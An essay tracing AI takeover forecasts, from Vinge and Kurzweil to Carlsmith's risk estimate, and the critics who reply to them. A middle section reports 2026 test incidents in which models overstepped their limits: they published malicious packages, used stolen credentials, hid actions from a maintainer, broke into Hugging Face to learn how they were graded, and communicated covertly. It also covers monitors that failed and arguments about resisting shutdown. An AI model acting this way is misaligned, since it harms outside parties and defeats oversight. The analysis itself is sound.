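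Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He argued that each advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage that banning it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He thought this would hold even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it. In 2025, the founders of the AI company Mechanize made a similar argument about competition.

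He argued that safety measures would fail. A confined machine that thought a million times faster than the people confining it would have years of its own time to think of "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. Building rules into the machine, as Asimov had imagined, would work only if the rules were strict, and strict rules would make it less capable than its unrestricted rivals. Competition would again lead people to choose the dangerous version.

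Vinge's argument works well against a ban by one country. It is weaker in his own extreme case, where every government is in deadly fear of the technology, because all of them would have reason to look for anyone still building it. Whether they succeeded would depend on how much equipment the builders needed and how easy it was to hide, which Vinge did not discuss.

Vinge took the possibility that the singularity might never happen more seriously than his admirers usually do. At a workshop in 1992, most participants had accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, but a minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed. If they were right, computers might be as much as ten billion times too weak to match the brain. In that case, Vinge said, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s and the singularity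 might never come. He also thought that small actions could still have a large effect on how it began, although he admitted that nobody might know which actions were the right ones.

### Kelly, Warwick, Kurzweil and de Garis

In *Out of Control* (1994), Kevin Kelly, the executive editor of *Wired*, argued that human systems had grown so complicated that engineers would have to borrow methods from biology to run them. Machines that could learn, repair themselves and evolve would also become as unruly as living things. Kelly gave no date, but he wrote that they would soon be autonomous and "out of our control", which he thought was "a great bargain".

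Kelly saw a need to "relinquish some of our total control", in the way a farmer gives up control of a meadow. This falls far short of giving machines decisive power, and is closer to what Winner called autonomous technology than to any story of robot rule. In *What Technology Wants* (2010), Kelly wrote that the evolution of new technologies "is inevitable; we can't stop it", but that the character of each technology is up to us, a view largely compatible with Heilbroner's.

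Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, argued in *March of the Machines* (1997) that companies would automate to save money and armies would give their weapons increasing independence because their enemies were doing the same. He also argued that some machines would modify themselves, and that any that happened to acquire a will to survive would be harder to switch off. He thought people would soon be "merely an insignificant historical dot". In the blurb, the publisher promised robots with the brainpower of cats within five years and robots more intelligent than humans in ten to fifty years.

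John Durant, reviewing the book in the *New Statesman*, asked why Warwick kept building robots if he believed this. A determinist can reply that one professor's resignation would make no difference. That reply is consistent, but every other robot builder can give it too, and if they all do, their shared belief helps bring about the outcome they call unavoidable.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor of reading machines and music synthesisers, relied on what he called the law of accelerating returns, which holds that evolution speeds up because each stage provides better tools for the next, and that technology continues the process. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he predicted that computers would reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and that people would merge with them. The subtitle of his *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* states that the pace of progress "means that our intelligent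 creations will soon eclipse us". *'Human' machines*, the Christian Science Monitor's review of the book, reported his nearer-term predictions that within ten years people would have a telephone that translated their speech into Japanese in their own voice, and that by 2020 to 2025 a $1,000 computer would match a human brain.

Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 20 million billion calculations a second, about two hundred times Moravec's estimate from the same year. If computers double in power every year, though, a two-hundredfold error moves the predicted date by less than eight years. Forecasters who extrapolate exponential growth can therefore be very wrong about the brain and still roughly agree about when machines will match it, provided that the growth continues and that computing power is what machines lack.

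Hugo de Garis, who worked on artificial brains in Kyoto in the 1990s, thought the machines' arrival would cause a political catastrophe before a technical one. He expected computing to make "artilects" possible, meaning artificial intellects vastly superior to people. In *The Artilect War* (2005) he predicted that humanity would split into Cosmists, who wanted to build artilects, and Terrans, who would fight to prevent it. He expected the war to come late in the twenty-first century and kill billions. He thought commercial and military demand would make the research very hard to stop, but he gave the Terrans a real chance of stopping it. He was therefore the least deterministic of the group about the machines, although he was close to fatalistic about the war.

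### Joy's call to stop

Bill Joy was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems and had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, traced his alarm to an argument he heard in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998, between Kurzweil and the philosopher John Searle, about whether people would become robots. Kurzweil gave him part of his forthcoming book, which quoted a passage suggesting that people might drift into depending on machines until switching them off "would amount to suicide". Joy saw some merit in this, then turned the page and found that Kaczynski had written it.

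Joy found similar predictions in Moravec's *Robot*. When North and South America joined, Moravec wrote, northern mammals with slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems wiped out almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. He argued that in a completely free market, robots would do the same to people by bidding up the price of energy and land until humans could not afford to live. He added that taxes could hold this off, perhaps for a long time. Joy asked his friend Danny Hillis, who had built supercomputers, about these ideas. Hillis said the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them.

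Joy accepted the forecast about computing and expected that by 2030 machines would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, enough to "implement the dreams of Kurzweil and Moravec". He worried about genetic engineering and nanotechnology as well as robotics, because the products of all three might copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a self-copying machine or organism can spread after a single accident. Using these technologies would also take little more than knowledge, so a small group could misuse them.

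Bill Joy thought something could still be done. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies and the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His main precedent was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons, which was followed by the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. He admitted that checking companies' compliance would be far harder than inspecting weapons laboratories, since robotics and genetics were mainly commercial. He also wanted scientists to adopt something like the Hippocratic oath and to report colleagues who broke it.

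Joy's precedent is weaker than he made it sound. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, as its former scientists and the Russian government had acknowledged years before Joy wrote. Vinge had this problem in mind, but the United States does not seem to have regretted giving up the weapons, so a country can sometimes drop a technology without caring much whether its rivals do. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply by Kurzweil's allies on the website Extropy.org, dismissed Joy's thoughts about relinquishment as unrealistic and complained of his "public show of ignorance" about earlier work.

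Joy agreed with the other futurists about what computers would be able to do, and thought people were heading toward that future with "no plan, no control, no brakes". Unlike the others, he did not combine this prediction with the belief that it was too late to change course.

### What the critics objected to

Some critics doubted that machines would ever be clever enough to replace humans. James Case, who reviewed *Robot* for *SIAM News*, wrote that little "in the annals of artificial intelligence" supported the thesis that robots would become superior to humans (Case (2000), in *Progress in Robotics*).

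Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, gave the best technical reason for doubt in "One Half a Manifesto" (2000). He pointed out that hardware had improved enormously while software had not. Programs had grown larger and more fragile, and nobody knew how to write one as large as Kurzweil's machines would need. He joked that a Windows crash would probably save humanity from superintelligent robots. Like Samuel in his exchange with Wiener, Lanier assumed that programmers would have to supply whatever intelligence a machine had. That assumption was wrong, because modern AI systems learn most of what they can do from data.

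Lanier's other complaint has held up better. He thought the futurists' outlook, which he called "cybernetic totalism", could do harm even if no such machine was ever built. People who believe a computer is about to surpass them may lower their own standards to make it look intelligent, and people who expect the world to be transformed around 2020 have less reason to fix its problems in the meantime.

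John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid answered Joy in 2000. They accused him of tunnel vision because he projected the technologies forward but left out the courts, governments, markets and protest movements that would react to them as they developed. They wrote that genetically modified food had looked unstoppable only a couple of years earlier, but public opposition had already forced its makers to retreat. They also thought robots were a long way from the social understanding that people learn by living among other people.

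The food example supports both sides. European opposition kept most genetically modified crops out of European fields, but farmers in the Americas kept planting them on a huge scale. Protest affected where the technology spread much more than whether it spread, as one would expect from Dafoe's argument about scale. Joy could also have replied that he was one of the social forces Brown and Duguid had in mind, since an alarmed engineer's warning on a magazine cover is part of how societies react.

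The London media theorists Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron had already attacked this outlook in "The Californian Ideology" (1995). They described it as a mixture of hippie idealism and free-market economics, united by the belief that technology would bring freedom if governments did not interfere. They countered that governments had paid for much of the computer industry and the early internet. They also mocked the dream of robot servants, arguing that technology can store and amplify human labour but people still have to invent, build and maintain the machines.

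Moravec's own history of AI supports Barbrook and Cameron's point about money. By his account, lavish American defence spending after Sputnik gave researchers $10 million computers in the 1960s, but cuts in the 1970s left them with much cheaper ones, so robots were limited to insect-level computing for thirty years. The Apollo programme for AI that he hoped for never happened, and his predicted date moved back by decades. Political decisions therefore strongly influenced when the technology arrived, even if they did not determine whether it would. Barbrook and Cameron's point about maintenance was true in 1995 and is still mostly true, but it does not refute Moravec, because he was predicting that it would stop being true.

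### Salvation by machine

Other critics thought the forecasts resembled religion. In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble argued that Western engineers since the Middle Ages had hoped to recover the perfection that Adam lost, and he treated AI as a recent expression of that hope. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made a closer comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers felt alienated in a corrupt world and expected God to replace it with a perfect one, where the righteous would live in purified bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil also found the human body inadequate and expected a new world in which minds would live on in better bodies, but they expected evolution or technological progress to bring it about instead of God.

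The futurists gave these critics plenty of material. Moravec told Platt that his ideas about resurrection were in some ways close to those of early theologians. He meant this fairly literally, since he expected future machines to be able to recreate everyone who had ever lived. Vinge ended his paper by quoting the physicist Freeman Dyson's remark that God is what mind becomes when it has passed beyond human comprehension. Kelly called the principles of self-sustaining systems "the laws of god". The hope of escaping the body has also lasted. In *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction*, Spinney (2026) reports that the host of a Silicon Valley dinner told guests who worked in AI that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically.

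The resemblance helps explain why intelligent people found these forecasts so attractive, and perhaps why they spoke of the machines' arrival as destiny, but it is much less useful for judging whether the forecasts were right. If the forecasters were hoping to be saved from death, they should tend to pick dates just within their own lifetimes, a pattern Kelly named the Maes–Garreau law. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for this pattern in 95 dated predictions and did not find it. Moravec would be 91 in 2040. Armstrong and Sotala did find that more than a third of the predictions placed AI fifteen to twenty-five years away, regardless of when they were made, which is a reason to be suspicious of the dates.

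### How the forecasts have held up

The forecasters mostly expected capable robots too early, but their predictions about machine thinking were much closer. As of late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In mathematics, "Quantifying the mathocalypse" (djbinder, December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. Robots have improved more slowly. "Can language models drive a humanoid robot?" (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) tested general-purpose models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid, and the best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

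| Forecast | Due | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Warwick's publisher: robots with a cat's brainpower | 2002 | Missed |
| Kurzweil, in The Christian Science Monitor: telephone that translates in the caller's own voice | about 2009 | On sale in 2025 |
| Moravec: robots able to do almost any simple chore | 2010 | Missed; robot vacuum cleaners are common, general helpers are not |
| Moravec: 100 trillion operations a second for $1,000 | about 2030 | Nearly met by graphics cards |
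| Vinge: intelligence greater than human | 2005–2030 | Met in some fields, such as parts of mathematics, but not in general |
| Kurzweil: human-level machine intelligence | 2029 | Open, and plausible |
| Moravec: freely moving robot with a human's intellect | 2040 | Open; the body is further behind than the mind |

Scores like these depend heavily on who assigns them. Kurzweil reviewed 108 of his own predictions from 1999 and judged 89 of them "entirely correct" by the end of 2009, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, which calls the exercise "difficult and contentious". Volunteers recruited by Armstrong rated fewer than half of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 as true or mostly true. The wording of the predictions also makes them hard to score. Fourmilab's *Books by Kurzweil, Ray* lists his prediction that a $1,000 personal computer of 2009 would perform about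 a trillion calculations a second. This was right if the computer had a good graphics card, but wrong by a factor of ten or more for the main processor alone.

Moravec was also wrong about the order in which machines would gain abilities. He expected robots to follow the order of animal evolution, with a lizard's abilities by 2010 and common-sense reasoning by about 2030. Instead, computers learned to discuss philosophy from text on the internet before they could reliably clean a bathroom. This affects his account of how people would lose control, which relied on robot factories competing for energy and materials and so required physically capable robots. He was further off on economics, telling Platt in 1995 that European unemployment was around 15 per cent and would essentially never fall. It was closer to 11 per cent at the time, and had fallen to about 6 per cent in the European Union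 by 2024.

Moravec and Vinge's general forecast, that hardware would keep improving and machine intelligence would follow, now looks much closer to the truth than their critics' expectation that AI would stay weak. They made it at a time when most people thought it absurd.

That success does not support the claim that nobody could have prevented what was predicted. To test such a claim, one would need to see people seriously try to stop a technology and fail, but between 1988 and 2026 governments and investors mostly tried to speed computing up. The forecasts may have helped them. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, has said that Kurzweil's book influenced him as a young man. If people build something because a prediction persuaded them to, the prediction's success is poor evidence that the thing would have arrived anyway. Nor do missed dates show that a technology is avoidable,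 since an unavoidable technology can still arrive late.

The forecasters have not been proved right about takeover either. Machines do not hold decisive power in 2026, and most of the predicted dates for human extinction or retirement have yet to arrive. Their claim about competition, which Butler had already made in 1872, has held up best. Companies and governments keep building more capable systems partly because they fear that rivals will, although Vinge made the much stronger claim that no agreement among them could ever hold.

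## The case that fear of takeover is rational

Turing gave no reason why machines would take control. Since the 1960s, mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have supplied one that does not depend on machines having the kind of will Samuel denied them. In this argument, people build systems more capable than themselves, and those systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and nobody switches it off. A capable enough system will therefore tend to gather resources and keep itself running, and people may lose the power to correct it.

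### From capable machines to lost control

In a 1965 paper, I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

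I. J. Good was too confident in thinking that an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last. But AI companies have begun to use AI to develop AI, as he described. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that a critic counted this figure against the company. The case for fearing takeover requires only that very capable systems exist, not that an explosion produces them, though an explosion would give people less time to notice that something was wrong.

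The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, so a capable system can't be assumed to have good aims or to be harmless. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the example of a program built to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent would make it better at losing, but would not give it the goal of winning.

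The computer scientist Stuart Russell repeated Wiener's warning about wrong instructions in *Human Compatible* (2019), using King Midas as the example. Modern methods add a difficulty because engineers no longer write down most of a system's behaviour. They reward whatever scores well in training and find out afterwards what the system has learned. In 2016, researchers at the AI company OpenAI rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game. The program found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, hitting the same targets, and it outscored human players without finishing the race.

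A system can also learn the wrong goal from a sensible reward. Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed this in 2022 with a game in which the player collects a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right. When the researchers moved the coin, the program often ran past it.

These failures did no harm, and most wrong goals would do none if the system pursuing them stayed easy to stop. In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro explained why stopping it might become difficult. He imagined a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. Unless its designers took special precautions, he argued, it would resist being turned off, because a robot that is off plays no chess. It would also try to acquire computing power and copy itself, since both would improve its play. Bostrom generalised the point, arguing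 that the same intermediate goals, including survival and acquiring resources, are useful for many different final goals. Russell gave the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, remarking that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

Omohundro's reasoning applies best to systems that plan a long way ahead. A program that answers one question and then stops has little use for money or for continuing to run. Even for a long-term planner, grabbing resources may hinder its goals more than it helps, particularly while people are watching. Russell also proposed a remedy, which is to build machines that are unsure what people want and treat their behaviour as evidence about it. Such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off, because their wish to do so suggests it is making a mistake. The tendency to resist correction therefore depends on how engineers design a system, though nobody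 yet knows how to build this uncertainty reliably into the most capable models.

A misaligned system, meaning one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, may be harder to fix than other faulty technology because it can work against the people trying to fix it. Carlsmith contrasts it with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not resist the cleanup. A system that can plan and accurately predict how people would react if they saw its goals has a reason to behave well until they can no longer stop it. Carlsmith lists ways it might then gain power, such as copying itself, paying or persuading people to help, and acquiring political influence. Much of this could be peaceful, since a system can earn money by selling useful services, as companies do.

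Carlsmith points out that a system could harm people without hating them, simply because they compete with it for resources or threaten to interfere with its plans. The argument does not require consciousness either, since a chess program plans several moves ahead whether or not it feels anything. It does assume that such systems are well described as having goals, and critics object that this treats machines as people. Humans could also lose power gradually, for different reasons, by handing decisions to systems that obey them.

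### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, broke the argument into six premises and estimated the probability that each would come true by 2070, assuming the earlier ones held. The last column below gives the running product of these probabilities.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build systems that plan, understand how power over people works, and beat the best humans at tasks such as research, strategy or hacking | 65% | 65% |
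| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build such systems so that they would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power in this way, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
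| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 per cent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

He also gave reasons for doubt. He left a 20 per cent chance that there would be no strong incentive to build planning systems, because collections of specialised programs might do the same work. He was unsure how hard it would be to make the systems safe enough for the circumstances they would actually meet. Testing might reveal most of the problems, and training against visible attempts to gain power might help a great deal. He also saw a very large gap between $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and the permanent defeat of humanity.

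Because the probabilities of the premises are multiplied together, changing any one of them changes the result in proportion. Carlsmith put the chance that safe systems are much harder to build at 40 per cent. Someone who puts it at 80 per cent gets about 10 per cent overall, while someone who puts it at 10 per cent gets 1.3 per cent. These two readers could agree about everything else, including the pace of progress and the greed of companies, and their estimates of the danger would still differ eightfold. In practice the gap would probably be wider, because a person who thinks safety is easy will usually also expect fewer accidents and better recoveries from them.

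Carlsmith tested low and high values for all the premises and got results from about 1 per cent to about 40 per cent. He said his own central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent, depending partly on his mood. He worried that long chains of premises can make an estimate too low, since people hesitate to give any single step a very high probability. He also noted a possible bias in the other direction, since most of the people he discussed the subject with were already concerned about it.

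The six premises do not assume that technology follows its own course. Carlsmith writes of incentives, and he allows that people may resist them. He mentions that countries have largely avoided human cloning and that several cut back nuclear power after accidents, and he thinks frightening AI failures might lead to international bans. A hard determinist would presumably put the first two premises at 100 per cent, because anything possible and profitable will arrive. This would raise the result from 5 per cent to about 10. Believing in inevitability therefore strengthens the fear, but someone who rejects determinism can still accept most of the argument.

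### What models did during tests in 2026

When Carlsmith wrote, there was little AI behaviour to observe. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found strong evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified goals, but no public example of one seeking power against its makers' intentions. The incidents of 2026 have added much more evidence, though more for some parts of the argument than for others.

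In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, a model had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target and was told that it had no internet access. The company that built the tests had misconfigured them, leaving internet access open.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 tried to publish malicious software on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. It needed an email address to register and a phone number to get the email address. To buy a phone number, it tried to use other people's payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email service, registered an account and published the software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security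 company's database.

Throughout this, the model described the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning. In July, Anthropic had largely accepted that explanation and called the incidents closer to operational failures. Its researchers then edited the evidence the model saw and reran it from various points in the record. Clearer signs that the systems were real changed its actions little, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and that its reasoning was biased towards carrying on. Another model abandoned its attack as soon as it worked out that its target was real, but it continued in most reruns.

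Mythos 5's search for a phone number is a small example of what Omohundro described. Nobody told the model to look for money, but money was useful for its task. The example deserves only limited weight, because the testers had told the model to attack something and had removed its usual safeguards. Anthropic also found no sign in the four incidents that a model had hidden its actions, worked with other models or pursued anything beyond the exercise. The incidents are good evidence that capable systems will pursue a task well past what their makers intended, but much weaker evidence that such systems will seek lasting power.

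The incidents are also evidence about whether people can spot a problem in time to correct it. Anthropic did not find one January incident until August. The company's checks before release had not shown that Mythos 5 would behave so badly. Its staff later tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, but these missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. Anthropic's other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour.

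AI models also concealed their actions and coordinated with one another in other incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped invent the standard method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, later described what seems to be the same case. According to his account, reported in Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026), the model posted malicious code, hid this from the project's maintainer, and created a fake user to argue that the code was reasonable. Kapoor and Narayanan's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face to find out how they were being graded in a test. In another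 case, OpenAI agents used an old wiki to communicate with one another despite restrictions.

These were accidents rather than small takeovers, because people could still shut the systems down and did. But they make it harder to claim that the argument applies only to imaginary machines.

### Low risk for now

The best evidence against fearing present models comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Its argument relied on claims that the models were unlikely to have strong abilities that tests had missed, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from the kinds of misalignment Anthropic knew about.

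Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's response in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

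The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication, but it removed nothing. That makes the criticism easier to trust than the reassurance, since the company had reason to prefer a more favorable review.

Sceptics are right that the public has no reason to fear the models METR considered, since specialists who looked for danger in them found little. That finding is much weaker evidence about their successors, because companies are spending enormous sums to remove the limits that made those models safe. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research, the activity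 on which Good's explosion depends.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which dealt with much weaker models, already based its reassurance partly on their limited capabilities. Models improved a great deal over the following year and the risk still looked low, which could give the sceptic some comfort. But the fact that models are still limited doesn't show when they will stop being so. If METR had been reassured by evidence that the models' goals were sound, that evidence might have carried over to more capable models built in the same way.

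Christiano opened his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, shortly after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, by saying that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots", and that a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He said the chance was "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. On a podcast published the following week, he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). He stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen.

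Christiano's forecast is consistent with METR's finding, because METR judged models that existed in July and Christiano was talking about models that companies might build next. He saw perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slowed down, and pointed to the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. He and calmer observers probably disagree mostly about how quickly capabilities will grow and whether anyone will have learned to control them by then.

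Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who hosted the lectures and whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, gave a more general warning. Field quotes him as saying that there are "not many examples in nature" of less intelligent systems controlling more intelligent ones. Carlsmith had considered a similar argument, that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, and found it suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. More importantly, chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people decide how to train their machines. Hinton also said that training a system to give answers people like does not ensure that it is pursuing the goals they intended. That point is harder to answer, and the 2026 incidents support it.

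### Numbers without a track record

One objection to percentages like Carlsmith's and Christiano's is that nobody has the track record to justify them. A weather forecaster who gives a 10 per cent chance of rain has made thousands of earlier forecasts that anyone can check, but no one has a record of predicting machine takeovers. Predictions about AI in general have a mixed record, as the missed dates of Moravec and Warwick show. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of losing control of AI "nascent" at best. She writes that there is no settled way to measure whether a system might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over a period of months.

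Carlsmith largely accepts this objection. He asks readers to treat his numbers as very tentative, and says he gives them because a phrase like "significant risk" would hide how far people disagree. His table makes disagreements clear, since a critic can point to the premise they reject and say how far their own estimate differs. The objection is a good reason to ignore the difference between 5 and 8 per cent, but it doesn't support a figure near zero, which would also need a track record that nobody has.

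A fear can also be rational at a low probability if the outcome is bad enough. American nuclear regulators aim to keep the chance of severe core damage at a reactor below about one in ten thousand a year. Carlsmith's lowest result, about 1 per cent by 2070, comes to roughly two in ten thousand a year, and the outcome would be far worse than a damaged reactor. This reasoning needs a limit, because otherwise people could justify any fear by imagining a terrible enough outcome. The probability itself needs some support, and Carlsmith's 1 per cent rests on an argument whose early steps people can already observe in small ways.

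Experts also disagree so widely that some people conclude the whole subject is guesswork. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) gives the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has worked on this danger for longer than almost anyone. The institute expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, thinks most current models are "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones (*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, evhub, 2025). Kapoor and Narayanan, who regard AI as a normal technology, place themselves between people who treat the 2026 incidents as a security problem and those who see a crisis of alignment. Hinton has suggested a 10 per cent chance of extinction within twenty years and, on another occasion, an existential risk above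 50 per cent.

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers about the chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answer was 5 per cent. The researchers' expertise in building AI does not make them experts in forecasting its effects, and many had probably thought about the question only briefly. Still, the survey suggests that the fear is not confined to a few people who talk mainly to each other, as Carlsmith worried his own circle did.

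Disagreement on this scale is a reason to distrust anyone who sounds certain, including those certain that nothing will happen. A reader who cannot judge the technical arguments has no good way to choose between Hubinger and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and would be unwise to adopt Christiano's roughly even odds on his authority alone. But to treat the danger as negligible, that reader would have to be confident that nearly all of these people overestimate it.

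## The case that fear of takeover rests on mistakes

Some critics think that nearly everyone who fears a machine takeover overestimates the danger because they misunderstand what AI is. These critics usually object that frightening accounts of AI leave out the humans who build and run it, and attribute wishes to the machines. A critic can hold this view without believing that AI is weak or that progress will stop.

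Johnson and Verdicchio made this case most fully in *AI Anxiety* (2017). The paper responded to warnings from Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, and to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in which a machine prepares in secret before attacking humanity. They blamed such fears on a failure to see the people around AI programs, confusion about the word "autonomy", and a habit of imagining where a technology will end up without considering the decisions that would take it there.

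### The trading program and the stock exchange

Johnson and Verdicchio call it "sociotechnical blindness" to discuss AI programs as if no people or institutions built, ran and maintained them. They point out that a program is only lines of code. It affects the world once someone installs it in a machine that does something people care about, such as heating a house or steering an aeroplane. A trading program can bid for shares, but the bid means something only because there is a stock exchange, with people who want to make money and companies behind the shares. They compare Bostrom's scenario to a global stock exchange where bots keep trading after all the investors and companies have gone.

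The comparison is a good answer to stories in which machines keep a human institution going for no reason. It is less effective against Bostrom's scenario, in which the machine uses human institutions only while they help it.

The fall in American share prices on 6 May 2010 offers some evidence for both sides. That afternoon, automated trading helped to drive prices down by several per cent in a few minutes. People had written every program, but nobody had decided that prices should collapse, and the fall was over before anyone understood it. An automatic five-second pause in one futures market helped to stop it, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Johnson and Verdicchio could fairly claim this as support, since people had designed the pause in advance and had the authority to cancel the trades. But people were present at every stage of the system and still lost control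 of it for a while.

Sociotechnical blindness is therefore a mistake, and it obscures who is responsible for an AI system. But correcting it is less reassuring than Johnson and Verdicchio suggest, because the people around a system may be too slow to stop it or may not know that anything is wrong.

Johnson and Verdicchio (2017) also warned, in *Reframing AI Discourse*, that public misunderstanding might eventually impede AI research. This has not happened so far, since spending on AI has grown enormously.

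### The chess robot's knife

Johnson and Verdicchio argue that calling machines "autonomous" misleads people. In humans, autonomy is the capacity to decide, choose and act. People connect it with freedom, and it is why they hold one another to rules. Computer scientists use the word for much more limited abilities. They may call a program autonomous because it generates numbers from the computer's clock, because its sensors collect data that no programmer specified, or because it can move around a room, as a robot vacuum cleaner does. In some of these cases the programmer cannot predict exactly what the program will do, as when the Go program AlphaGo surprised its makers, but none of them involves free will. Someone who hears "autonomous" and thinks of the human kind will expect a machine to have its own interests and act on them.

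Johnson and Verdicchio think Omohundro began with a metaphor and ended up taking it literally. In the version of his example that they criticise, a chess robot becomes a killer, since nothing in its goal counts against murder, and robs banks to pay for more computing power. They reply that "goal", "drive" and "self-protection" do not mean the same thing in a robot as in a person. They also ask "who put the knife in the hand of the robot?" To stab anyone, the robot would need a hand that can grip, software to move the hand, and sensors to locate the victim. Someone must have built all that, or at least given the robot the means to acquire it.

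This reply was stronger in 2017 than it is now. Most AI systems then did one job, and adding a new ability usually required new engineering. A general-purpose model has many abilities from the start, and companies connect it to email, the internet and payment systems because customers want it to use them. In the cybersecurity tests that went wrong in 2026, the equivalent of the knife was an internet connection that a contractor had left open by mistake. Johnson and Verdicchio's question still has an answer in that case, but nobody had decided to give the system that access.

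Their criticism of Omohundro's vocabulary is fair, but his reasoning does not depend on it. A chess program defends its queen without caring about it, because moves that lose the queen tend to lose the game. An opponent who expects the program to neglect its queen because it has no real interests will do badly. Similarly, a system that plans far enough ahead may choose actions that keep it running because they score better, even though it has no fear of being switched off.

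Johnson and Verdicchio admit that nobody has refuted computationalism, the view that human thought is a kind of computation. But they argue that, whether or not it is true, people would have to decide to treat something in a computer as equivalent to human autonomy. That may be true when the question is whether a machine deserves blame or rights, but people's ability to stop a machine does not depend on how they describe it.
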